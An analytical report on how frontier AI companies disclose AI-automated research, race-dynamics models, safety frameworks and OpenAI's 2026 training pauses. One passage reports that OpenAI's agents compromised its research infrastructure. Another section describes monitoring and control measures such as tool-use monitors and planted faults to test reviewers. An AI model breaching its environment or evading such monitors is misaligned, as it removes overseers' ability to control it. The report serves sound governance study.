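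A rival can use these answers to judge the industry but not a particular competitor, because the study does not disclose each person's employer. The answers are also more than a year old, and METR's data suggest that much of the recent acceleration came after the interviews.

The CSET report draws on a similar group of people but uses a different method. In July 2025 the centre held a closed workshop over a day and a half with participants from frontier companies, government, universities and civil society. They discussed how automation might develop and which indicators would distinguish one path from another, but the centre did not poll them. Some participants helped write up the results.

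Based on private conversations, the report concludes that heavy use of AI inside the companies is real and not just marketing. One company employee described using internal tools to generate about a thousand training environments, far more than one person could have built. Workshop participants agreed that an extreme acceleration was possible and could surprise governments, but they differed widely on how likely it was.

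They also found that better data might not settle the disagreement. Some participants expected rapid progress towards systems far beyond human ability, others expected progress to level off, and each group could explain away evidence for the other's view. If AI automates more tasks each month, an optimist about speed expects it to automate everything soon. A sceptic replies that companies are automating the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, and that progress will stall when those run out. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, sceptics saw a basic limit, while optimists saw a software problem that somebody would fix.

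Even with excellent intelligence, a company might therefore learn exactly how much of a competitor's research AI does and still not know whether the competitor is about to pull away. The workshop nevertheless favoured collecting more data. It identified both researchers' own impressions and measures of how fast training methods improve as valuable and feasible to gather now.

### Why companies exaggerate and why they keep quiet

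The most obvious reason for a company to sound ambitious is to raise money. One start-up founder told Field and colleagues that the laboratories "need to raise another $20 billion every year", which means managing investors' expectations. Bold goals also help to recruit researchers, some of whom leave universities for large budgets and ambitious projects. And a company that persuades lawmakers that self-improving AI is close is more likely to be included when they discuss how to respond.

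Companies have equally good reasons to stay silent. Details of how they use AI in research could help rivals or attract thieves, and admitting that research has sped up may trigger duties under their own safety frameworks or invite regulation. CSET adds that collecting good data takes effort, and companies often have little incentive to do it.

These pressures affect different kinds of information, so they don't cancel out. A company can impress investors by disclosing how much work AI does, while protecting itself by withholding its methods. Anthropic's disclosures fit that pattern, with striking figures on AI-written code in June and heavy redactions to METR's evidence in November. Competitors should therefore expect public figures on the scale of automation to err on the high side, and should not assume that a company withholding technical detail has nothing worth protecting.

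Anthropic's June warning shows how hard it is to separate a developer's motives. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), the company raised $65 billion in late May at a valuation of $965 billion, and reportedly filed confidentially to go public on 1 June. It published the warning, *When AI builds itself*, on 4 June and released new models on 9 June.

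Critics saw the paper as marketing. Fudan University argues that the figures Anthropic used to show danger also showed investors how advanced the company was. The AI researcher Gary Marcus called the paper a "bait and switch" because Anthropic warned about machines that improve themselves but mostly gave evidence of faster programming under human supervision. Altman had already accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", though he was not a neutral judge, as the head of its main competitor.

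Clark gave Axios a different reason for publishing, saying the company wanted lawmakers to know about the subject before they started hearing about it in earnest (*Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, 2026). That motive is plausible, but it doesn't answer the complaint about timing.

The better reply is that Anthropic had been saying similar things for some time. In early May, Clark gave his forecast of at least 60% by the end of 2028, and that same week Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the company's new research agenda described AI speeding up its own development. More than a year earlier, Anthropic had told the White House to expect very powerful AI soon. In the June paper, it also warned that its eightfold figure for code overstated the gain in productivity, which would be odd if its only aim was to raise the share price.

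Anthropic may still have had a commercial motive. It was also raising money in May, and companies of its size raise money often. But the earlier statements make it unlikely that Anthropic invented its concern with the listing in mind. Readers have more reason to distrust the paper's choice of figures and its timing than to doubt that the concern is sincere.

The criticism returned in November, when METR's assessment appeared two weeks before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, discussed the redactions alongside a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. An outside assessor makes exaggeration harder, but investors and everyone else still had to take the most useful evidence on trust.

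### What the law makes companies disclose

If incentives distort voluntary statements, compulsory ones might be more reliable. Three sets of rules touch on the use of models inside a company:

| Rules | What they ask about internal use | Who receives it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework that covers catastrophic risk from internal use, and regular summaries of any assessments of that risk | The public gets the framework; the state's Office of Emergency Services gets the summaries | In force since January 2026 |
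| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework broadly similar to California's | The public, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Safety and security reports on models that signatories put on the EU market | The European Commission's AI Office | Voluntary; published in July 2025 as a way to comply with the binding AI Act |

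California's law comes closest to addressing the subject. By default, the largest developers must send their summaries every three months, and they must also report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. But the law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines by deaths and financial damage. A developer that had automated half its research and judged the danger low could comply without disclosing that automation. The summaries go to state officials in confidence, so competitors don't learn from them directly.

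The European code is limited by the scope of the AI Act, which CSET notes may not cover internal use of a model outside the EU, where most frontier developers do their research. Signing the code is also optional, and Meta declined in 2025.

CSET concluded in January that these measures did little to reveal how far automation had gone. Ten months later, Pistillo and colleagues reached much the same view of existing and proposed laws, and described current disclosure as voluntary and sporadic, with each company using its own measures. In October, Perrigo (2026) called a new report on companies' work towards self-improving AI "a rare look" in TIME's *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race to Build Self-Improving AI*.

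Pistillo and colleagues suggest measures that are harder to inflate than counts of code or agents. One is to plant deliberate faults in agents' work, such as a hidden weakness in a code change, and record how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. US airport security already tests screeners this way, by projecting images of fake weapons onto their displays. Another is to list the decisions that only people may make and record every time an agent makes one anyway. An official body would set the standard and independent assessors would check the results. California's Government Operations Agency has separately recommended that companies report how automated each part of their research is.

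Compulsory reporting has drawbacks. People with government experience told the CSET workshop that companies were often willing to share information informally. Strict rules could leave lawyers to decide what companies tell officials, and could write into law measures that soon go out of date. OpenAI went from 3.1 to 5.7 agent-workdays in about two months, which shows how quickly the meaning of a number can change. As a compromise, the report proposes that companies give governments detailed information in private and give the public a more general account. Rivals would then have to rely on the general account or on a regulator's assurance.

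### Can staff tell outsiders what they know?

Employees could correct a misleading company statement if they can speak without losing their jobs. Even a public dispute over a dismissal may not show whether they can speak without that risk.

In a hypothetical case, a company lets an outside evaluator examine its research, then fires a safety researcher who dealt with the evaluator. The company says the researcher gave the evaluator confidential details. The researcher says the evaluator couldn't have judged the risks without them.

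Both accounts could be partly right. A company that gives an outside evaluator access needs rules about what staff may pass on, and someone can break those rules while trying to do the job well. An outsider cannot say whether the company punished the researcher for being careless or for being candid without knowing what the researcher shared and which rule that broke.

The effect on other staff depends less on who was right. An employee who doesn't know what they may disclose, and has just seen a colleague lose a job over a borderline case, has good reason to say less. That would also weaken outside assessments, the highest-ranked evidence in the table, because assessors rely on interviews to make sense of the records a company gives them. METR spoke to about fifteen people at Anthropic. If they had feared for their jobs, its report would have been less reliable, and readers might not have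 been able to tell.

The law gives such conversations little protection. Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and automating AI research is legal. California's SB 53 goes further by protecting certain safety staff who report a serious danger to the public, but only if they tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. It doesn't cover reports to an independent evaluator such as METR.

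Field proposes two ways around the problem. Congress could question chief executives and senior researchers under oath, which would make misleading answers riskier. The US government's AI evaluation centre could also run an ongoing programme of anonymous interviews with researchers at the leading companies, so that officials learn what staff expect independently of what their employers announce. Anonymity would protect the staff but, as in Field's own study, would also make it harder to attribute their answers to a particular company.

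## Does knowing a rival's progress make a race more dangerous?

The best-known formal model of an AI race suggests that the race becomes more dangerous when competitors know more about each other, although most proposals for disclosure assume it becomes safer. In that model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), teams took the most care when no team knew how capable anyone was, itself included. Later models have produced different results, mainly because they make different assumptions about luck, the size of the gap between competitors, and whether companies can react to what they learn.

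### How information can make teams less careful

Each team in the model has a capability *c*, a random number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *μ*. It then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI, so adding safety sets a team back as much as losing the same amount of capability. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts everyone.

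A team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* measures enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins safely, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only with safety below *s* − *Δ*, so winning is worth at most *s* − *Δ* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower has no reason to cut corners as long as

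*s* − *Δ* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *Δ*/*e*

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most *Δ*/*e*, capped at 1, without giving the follower a reason to overtake it. With *e* at 0.8 and a lead of 0.2, the limit is 0.25. If the leader chose 0.5, the follower could win with safety just under 0.3. Winning would be worth almost 0.3 to the follower, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.1.

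Now suppose neither team knows either capability. Their positions are identical, so they choose the same safety level and each wins half the time. Lowering safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and turning a loss into a win is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*. But the team also gives up *ε* of safety in the half of cases it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

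*se*/*μ* = 1/2, so *s* = *μ*/(2*e*)

again with a maximum of 1.

If *μ* and *e* are both 0.8, safety is one half when the teams have no information. With full information, safety depends on the size of the lead, which averages *μ*/3 for two random capabilities. Average safety is then *μ*/(3*e*), or one third. Both figures agree with the paper's general formulas. Full information therefore raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%.

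A team that can see a rival just behind it has more reason to skip precautions, because it knows that taking one more could lose it the race. If it couldn't see how close the rival was, it would also have to consider all the cases in which the precaution would make no difference to who wins.

### What companies already know

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought the real situation was close to total ignorance, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Frontier developers now track their own progress closely, so the useful comparison for them is between knowing only their own capability and knowing everyone's.

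A team that has one rival and knows only its own capability chooses safety of *c*/(1 + *e*), so weaker teams take more risks. In the example above, disclosure would make the race slightly safer, raising the winner's average safety from about 0.30 to the one third under full information.

The table shows the winner's average chance of avoiding disaster, worked out from the paper's formulas with *e* at 0.8.

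| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *μ* = 0.8 | 50% | 30% | 33% |
| Five teams, *μ* = 0.8 | 20% | 16% | 17% |
| Two teams, *μ* = 2 | 100% | 73% | 65% |

A higher *μ* means that differences in capability matter more relative to what a team can gain by cutting corners. This makes every version of the race safer, but it also makes full disclosure more dangerous than private knowledge. When teams know only their own capability, the winner takes big risks only if all the teams are weak, which is uncommon, whereas under full disclosure the winner takes big risks whenever the runner-up is close. The abstract's claim that danger increases the more teams know is too sweeping, because the paper's formulas show that going from private to public knowledge can reduce the danger.

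In the first two rows, the number of teams matters more than what they know. Going from two teams to five cuts the chance of avoiding disaster by roughly half or more. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge. But in a race with private knowledge and a high *μ*, extra teams can reduce the danger because a weak team is less likely to win.

The model omits regulators and negotiation, and teams choose only once, so nothing they learn can change a later decision. It also assumes that every team is racing, so teams learn about each other's capability but not each other's intentions. A real company may not know whether a competitor has an automated research programme at all. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several of these simplifications and warn that secrecy could make it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement.

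### When knowing more makes a race safer

In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a lead only improves a state's odds, by an amount that depends on the race's "decisiveness". In a highly decisive race, a small lead nearly guarantees victory. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge in such races, as in the bottom row of the table, but safer in less decisive ones.

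Disclosure can help even when luck doesn't dominate the race. In the example Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge becomes safer once decisiveness falls below about 6. At that level, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, and one with a lead of 0.5 wins about 95%. Two states that know they are close have less reason to give up their last precautions if luck might decide the race anyway. States that don't know each other's progress are slower to become careful, because the weak ones still gamble.

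Nobody has measured how decisive the race to automate AI research is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a race becomes more decisive as people become more certain how to build the technology. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists on opposing sides still published important results. Secrecy and funding grew as the estimates converged. Altman has said that OpenAI can predict fairly well what its separate improvements will achieve together. If he is right, the frontier AI race may be becoming more decisive, which would weaken the case for publishing exact capabilities.

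Less encouragingly, they find that both sides take less care if the loser's work can also cause a disaster, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. This case seems closer to the situation of frontier companies, since they all run powerful models internally.

A close race isn't always the most dangerous kind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gain knowledge over many rounds. In each round, a state can wait, deploy a version of the technology it understands well, or deploy a more powerful version it understands less. If the states are bitter enemies and the one behind is fairly capable, it cuts corners to have a chance of winning, and the danger falls if it catches up. If enmity is only moderate, or the one behind is too weak to have much chance, it holds back, and the danger is lower while it stays behind. Learning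 that a rival is well behind can therefore be reassuring or alarming, depending on how hostile the states are and how capable the rival is.

Some evidence from human players supports this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's previous actions. A laboratory game is very different from a company board's decisions, but the result suggests that people pay attention to a rival's conduct as well as its position.

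Stafford and colleagues also show how safety research can increase the risk of disaster. Suppose a company uses a version of its technology with a 10% risk of disaster because the more powerful version has a 40% risk. Researchers then cut the 40% to 20%, and the company decides that is good enough and switches, which doubles the risk from 10% to 20%. If researchers had cut it to 5%, the switch would have halved the risk.

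This effect, called risk compensation, arises only when competitors are not yet using the riskiest versions of a technology, so that a safety improvement can tempt them to start. Once the technology is safe enough, further improvements always reduce the danger, and bitter rivals reach that point sooner than friendly ones. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, a post by the same research group, adds that risk compensation can happen without competition but that competition often makes it worse.

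### Models of the current race

Economists published several models in 2026 with today's AI companies in mind. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that keep developing until each decides to stop for good. Every advance at the frontier risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, neither will go beyond a certain limit, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and stop too. If the firms learn of each other's stopping too slowly, it can also happen that neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

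In the paper's numerical example, endless racing becomes self-sustaining only if a firm takes more than 15 units of time, on average, to learn that its rival has stopped. The race would lead to disaster after one unit on average, so the news would have to be very slow. But this result assumes each firm is sure its rival would respond sensibly.

If a firm suspects that its rival might never stop, faster news about the rival's conduct can do harm. Two firms that had planned to stop together may each prefer to carry on until they see that the other has stopped, and the faster the news, the less each loses by waiting. But in the same example, this problem arises only if a firm thinks there is less than about a 12% chance that its rival would ever stop. Even then, stopping first becomes worthwhile if the news is fast enough. The firms in this model learn about each other's conduct, but a real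 pause would be much harder to verify.

In their next paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study hidden internal models. They assume that safety work advances at a steady rate and that danger begins when the most advanced AI gets ahead of it. Firms can pace themselves by limiting their speed so that safety keeps up. But each firm's latest progress stays hidden for a fixed time, so a firm that secretly goes at full speed builds a lead before its rival can respond. If safety advances at half of full speed, hiding for six months gives the firm a lead equal to three months of full-speed work.

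The effect of a delay in learning about a rival's progress depends on the risk of disaster. Firms race regardless of the delay when the risk is low, and can pace themselves regardless of the delay when it is high enough. At risks in between, pacing lasts only if the delay is short. Racing remains possible in all three cases, so openness makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the delay by embedding outside evaluators, such as METR, in companies to follow their internal research.

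The most direct model of automated AI research, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), supports publishing much more. It follows three companies from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months if the companies race, and 69 months if a common rule limits the share of computing power they spend on capability research.

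Gan finds that without such a rule, the companies would slow to the same 69-month pace if each immediately published all its capability findings. No company could then get ahead, and each would bear the full danger its research created because its findings would advance everyone's AI. Gan points out that real releases are late and incomplete, and that they reach foreign rivals. The figures are only illustrative because they start from another group's scenario, in which racing at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe.

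### Two opposite mistakes

A company that misjudges its rivals can race against a programme that doesn't exist or is far behind, or it can ignore one that is close. In the 2013 model, with *e* at 0.8, a leader that knows it is 0.6 ahead would choose a safety level of 0.75. If it wrongly believes its lead is only 0.1, it will choose 0.125. It still wins, but the chance of disaster rises from 25% to 87.5%.

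The leader can also make the opposite error and overestimate its lead. If the true lead is 0.1 but the leader believes it is 0.6, it chooses safety of 0.75. A follower that notices can win with safety just under 0.65, which leaves about a 35% chance of disaster. If the leader had known the true lead, the chance would have been 87.5%. In this model, complacency loses the leader the race but makes everyone safer. In reality, complacency could end worse, because a company that is suddenly overtaken can panic and start cutting corners.

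The United States made both mistakes about the Soviet Union at almost the same time. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in October 1957 that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and could have hundreds as early as 1959. This supposed lead became known as the missile gap. When the United States discovered its error in 1961, it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

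Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Americans might not have raced if Khrushchev had proved his claims, because a state that knows it is far behind may give up. Their argument is hard to test. The false belief in a missile gap may have started the American build-up, but the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, most of them after it knew the gap was imaginary.

The United States underestimated Soviet progress on satellites, which delayed a race but did not prevent one. President Eisenhower gave the US programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States then rushed, failed in a December test and launched its first satellite in January 1958.

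People can also continue to fear a rival after the evidence for that fear is gone. Concern about a German atomic bomb helped drive the American project, and Newsweek reported in 1947 that Albert Einstein "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known Germany would fail to build one.

Chinese AI developers are an obvious example of rivals whose progress could be overestimated, as the Soviet Union's was during the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. An American company might mistake their use of AI in research for a crash programme to automate it, and start racing to keep up. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing also makes opponents more likely to race, so the mistake might lead Chinese developers to start such a programme. Companies could also underestimate a rival. A competitor reassured by Google DeepMind's October finding of no significant acceleration would have been surprised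 in November, when Kavukcuoglu credited self-improvement for much of the laboratory's progress.

### What should a company disclose?

"Transparency" covers at least four kinds of information, and the arguments above support disclosing some of them more than others.

| What a company discloses | Argument for | Argument against |
|---|---|---|
| Methods: how it speeds up research | If everyone publishes at once, nobody can pull ahead (Gan) | Partial disclosure may only bring followers closer |
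| Capability: what its best models can do | Companies may find they are far apart (Emery-Xu and colleagues), and a secret sprint becomes harder (Fudenberg and Koh) | In a decisive race, close rivals cut corners when they can see each other |
| Dates: when it expects to automate research | Rivals and governments can prepare, and a late date may calm exaggerated fears | Dates are easy to bluff with, and an early one may provoke a race |
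| Safeguards: what precautions it takes | People respond to how a rival behaves | A rival may see an opening, and safer technology may encourage riskier use |

The case for publishing methods is the hardest to apply in practice, because Gan's result depends on everyone publishing everything immediately. If only one company publishes, its followers catch up, and in the 2013 model halving the leader's gap halves the level of safety it can maintain while staying ahead. Anthropic's stated reason for its redactions, that the details could speed up other developers, is therefore reasonable for methods but much weaker for a general statement of how fast research is going. Companies might also trade methods. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which a leader shares other technical discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology.

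None of these models includes published dates. A date is a claim about future capability that nobody can check yet, so it has the same weakness as Khrushchev's boast. OpenAI's target of March 2028 could lead a competitor to speed up even if OpenAI ends up missing it. A date is more useful when it comes with evidence of current progress, because a rival can then judge whether to believe it.

Disclosing safeguards carries some risk, even though it seems safer than disclosing anything else. In the 2013 model, a leader that is 0.2 ahead and publicly commits to a safety level of 0.5 gives its rival a reason to choose less safety. Disclosure also does little to slow the race. Gan calculates that if every company had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the chance of catastrophe in a race would fall from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% under a common limit on research. The companies would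 be more careful, but each would still gain as much as before from finishing first.

The models imply that capability is best disclosed quickly but approximately, through someone both sides trust. METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its AI models about twice as fast as before is an example. Even a report that rough would have exposed an error as large as the missile gap. But two nearly level companies could not learn from it which of them is a few weeks ahead, and that is the knowledge most likely to make them drop their precautions.

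## How has competition affected each developer's own decisions to slow down?

In the race models, each company takes its rivals into account when choosing its level of safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have described in their safety frameworks how they would make that choice, and all three allow themselves to do less if a competitor goes ahead without strong safeguards. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed some training in 2026 without waiting for a rival to do the same. The delays were short, and OpenAI's figures suggest that one of its restrictions redirected research more than it reduced it.

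### What the frameworks allow if a rival goes ahead

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published on 15 April 2025, allows the company to adjust "the level of safeguards" it requires if another developer builds or releases a highly dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that the other developer has done so, and judge that adjusting its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium risk".

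Those conditions are fairly strict, but they apply only when OpenAI formally changes its requirements. When its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews an individual release, it also considers rivals' models, weighing the "baseline risk from other deployments" among other things. A competitor's careless release could therefore help a new OpenAI model pass an ordinary review.

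Anthropic started from a much stricter position. In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, it promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer) if its safety procedures could not keep up. The promise was always conditional, since Anthropic had also warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. Firstpost reports that the company told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, separates what the company will do regardless of others from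 what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

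Neither promise covers a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards, although the 2013 race model predicts that developers will cut the most corners when a race is close. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it might pause in other circumstances too. It now says it would "strongly consider" doing so, which leaves the decision to its judgement at the time.

Anthropic's promise to hold back while leading also depends on information it is unlikely to have. Its definition of "highly capable" is meant to match the acceleration threshold it said in November it had met, so the first half of the condition may now hold. The second half requires clear evidence about competitors, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't publish enough about their research for Anthropic to rule out that either company is close. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation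 applies. A rival that conceals slow progress therefore makes Anthropic less likely to feel bound to wait.

Google has no separate rule about competitors. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of 17 April, it considers rivals' models as part of its ordinary assessment of misuse. Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if similarly capable public models "have few mitigations". It may also accept weaker security for a model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, if that security matches what other developers use for similar models. Unlike OpenAI, it doesn't promise to announce such a decision or to stay ahead of the competitor's standard. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* dates the earlier versions to May 2024, February 2025 and September 2025, and criticises version 3.1 for relying on internal judgement with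 little outside accountability.

Google's reasoning makes some sense for misuse. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from one public model, a second that offers the same help may change little. The reasoning works badly for automated research, because every company with poorly controlled agents creates a separate chance of an accident. If two companies each have an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 19%.

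Google seems to recognise the difference, at least partly. It lists rivals' models as a factor for misuse but not for AI research, although its allowance on security covers both areas. OpenAI's rule applies to self-improvement as well as to weapons and hacking, so much depends on how strictly the company judges the effect on overall risk.

### What happens when AI can do the research

OpenAI and Google each have two thresholds for AI research ability. Google's security levels follow a scale from the research institute RAND, on which a higher number means protection against more capable thieves.

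| Threshold | What the AI can do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard |
| OpenAI, Critical | Fully automates AI research, shown either by a superhuman research agent or by a new generation of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards |
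| Google, acceleration level 1 | Has helped make AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Security level 3, and a reviewed safety case before release or high-risk internal use |
| Google, automation level 1 | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost | Security level 4, which Google says the whole field must adopt, and a reviewed safety case as above |

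Google can keep developing a model after the model crosses either of the company's thresholds. OpenAI's High threshold requires better security but no change of pace. Only OpenAI's Critical threshold calls for a halt, and that halt could come late. One test for Critical is whether progress has run at five times the 2024 pace for "several months". If that means six months, OpenAI would make two and a half years' progress at the 2024 pace before the test was met. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes this criticism, and adds that OpenAI has not defined a generation of models precisely enough to measure. The other test could stop development sooner, but it depends on OpenAI's judgement of what counts as a superhuman researcher.

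OpenAI has the same halt rule for hacking ability, and one of its models has already reached the Critical level in that area. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out that the company hadn't yet worked out what it would do at that point. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the company's new model, Astra, as Critical under the 2025 framework. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework for its new practices.

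By then OpenAI had introduced stricter safeguards for Astra and begun releasing it. That may have been reasonable, but it exposes a weakness in the rule. A company that halts until it has specified safeguards can end the halt as soon as it writes a standard it finds acceptable. If a competitor is about to release a similar model, the company has a strong reason to write one quickly.

### Evidence that rivalry has hurried developers

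Reports of haste at AI companies often come from anonymous sources. The Decoder noted reports from April 2025 that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Those reports relied largely on unnamed people familiar with the testing.

OpenAI's own framework from the same month supports the part of the story about OpenAI fitting its testing to a faster schedule. The company wrote that it could release better models "more often than ever" and needed automated tests suited to "a faster cadence of model deployment". But it attributed the speed to advances in reasoning models, which need less new training for each improvement, and did not mention pressure from rivals. It also did not say how much time testers had lost, so that claim relies on the unnamed sources alone.

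Altman's "code red" of December 2025 is clearer evidence of rivalry. Soon after Google launched Gemini 3, he told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT and delay other projects, including advertising, according to press reports of an internal memo. A competitor's release could evidently change OpenAI's priorities within weeks. But the reports concerned a consumer product and are not evidence that OpenAI skipped safety work or sped up the automation of its research.

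The strongest documentary evidence concerns Anthropic, because the company gave competition as a reason for abandoning its pledge to pause. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by Mowshowitz, treats the change as a question of trust and asks how far Anthropic broke its promises. The answer matters to competitors as well as the public, because if a developer can withdraw a promise when keeping it becomes burdensome, its rivals have little reason to rely on that promise when deciding how fast to go.

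### OpenAI's restrictions in the summer of 2026

The best-documented slowdown began on 20 July 2026, after OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, a discovery connected with the security incident that had also affected another company. OpenAI temporarily shut down its container service, which supplies the isolated environments where models run code during training. It restored a more limited version fairly quickly, then examined each kind of work separately before letting it resume.

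OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. During the pause, it strengthened the research environments, tried to break into them and extended its monitoring. Some experiments with Astra-class models continued between 20 July and 6 August, but OpenAI says most of the computing power they used went to testing the new protections.

On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have Critical hacking ability and imposed further limits. It restricted Astra to more secure environments and began monitoring the model whenever it used tools. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

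OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that these measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the inference it covered. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and a significant number of Astra workloads had not resumed.

OpenAI did all this without a public commitment from any rival to do the same, but its leaders were still thinking about competitors. At a briefing that day, Pachocki spoke of the urgency of preparing for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

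Semafor attributes to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the view that no company can slow down alone without regulation. The summer's events are limited evidence against this view, because OpenAI's own systems had failed and it would have had to repair them even without competitors or concern for the public. OpenAI also moved on quickly. Kahn reports that it had begun releasing Astra by early September, within about a month of the August limits.

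OpenAI later disclosed another pause in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that halting training and evaluation of its most capable models had hurt its competitive position. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), a Chinese news report based on TechCrunch's coverage, dates this pause to September and says it followed several security incidents. The summer restrictions are more useful for judging what a pause achieves, because OpenAI published figures on where the computing power went.

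### Slowing one model and slowing a company

In the week after 7 August, the computing power OpenAI gave to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by a further 59.2%. The amount for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. OpenAI did not publish the underlying amounts, but these percentages are enough to work out how the computing power was split between the two.

Let *a* be the Astra class's share of the total just before the limits, so that the other models had 1 − *a*. The rise for the other models was 85% of the fall for Astra, which means that

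0.172 × (1 − *a*) = 0.85 × 0.592 × *a*

Solving this gives *a* ≈ 0.255, or about a quarter. If the total before the limits was 100 units, the change looked like this:

| | Before the August limits | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Astra class | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

OpenAI cut the computing power for its most restricted models by well over half, but the total fell by only about 2% because researchers found other uses for the chips. Those uses offset about 85% of the cut. That figure is rounded, but even with an offset of 80%, the total would have fallen by only about 3%. OpenAI writes that computing power under new controls "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* calls the chart behind these figures the most useful thing in OpenAI's September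 posts.

The figures cover only the reinforcement-learning work OpenAI analysed, not all of its computing. They also start from a week when Astra-class work had already shrunk after 20 July, so a quarter was probably less than its normal share. An hour of computing on an older model may also contribute less to progress than an hour on Astra, in which case research slowed by more than 2%. It is hard to say how much more, because researchers often test methods on weaker models before applying them to stronger ones.

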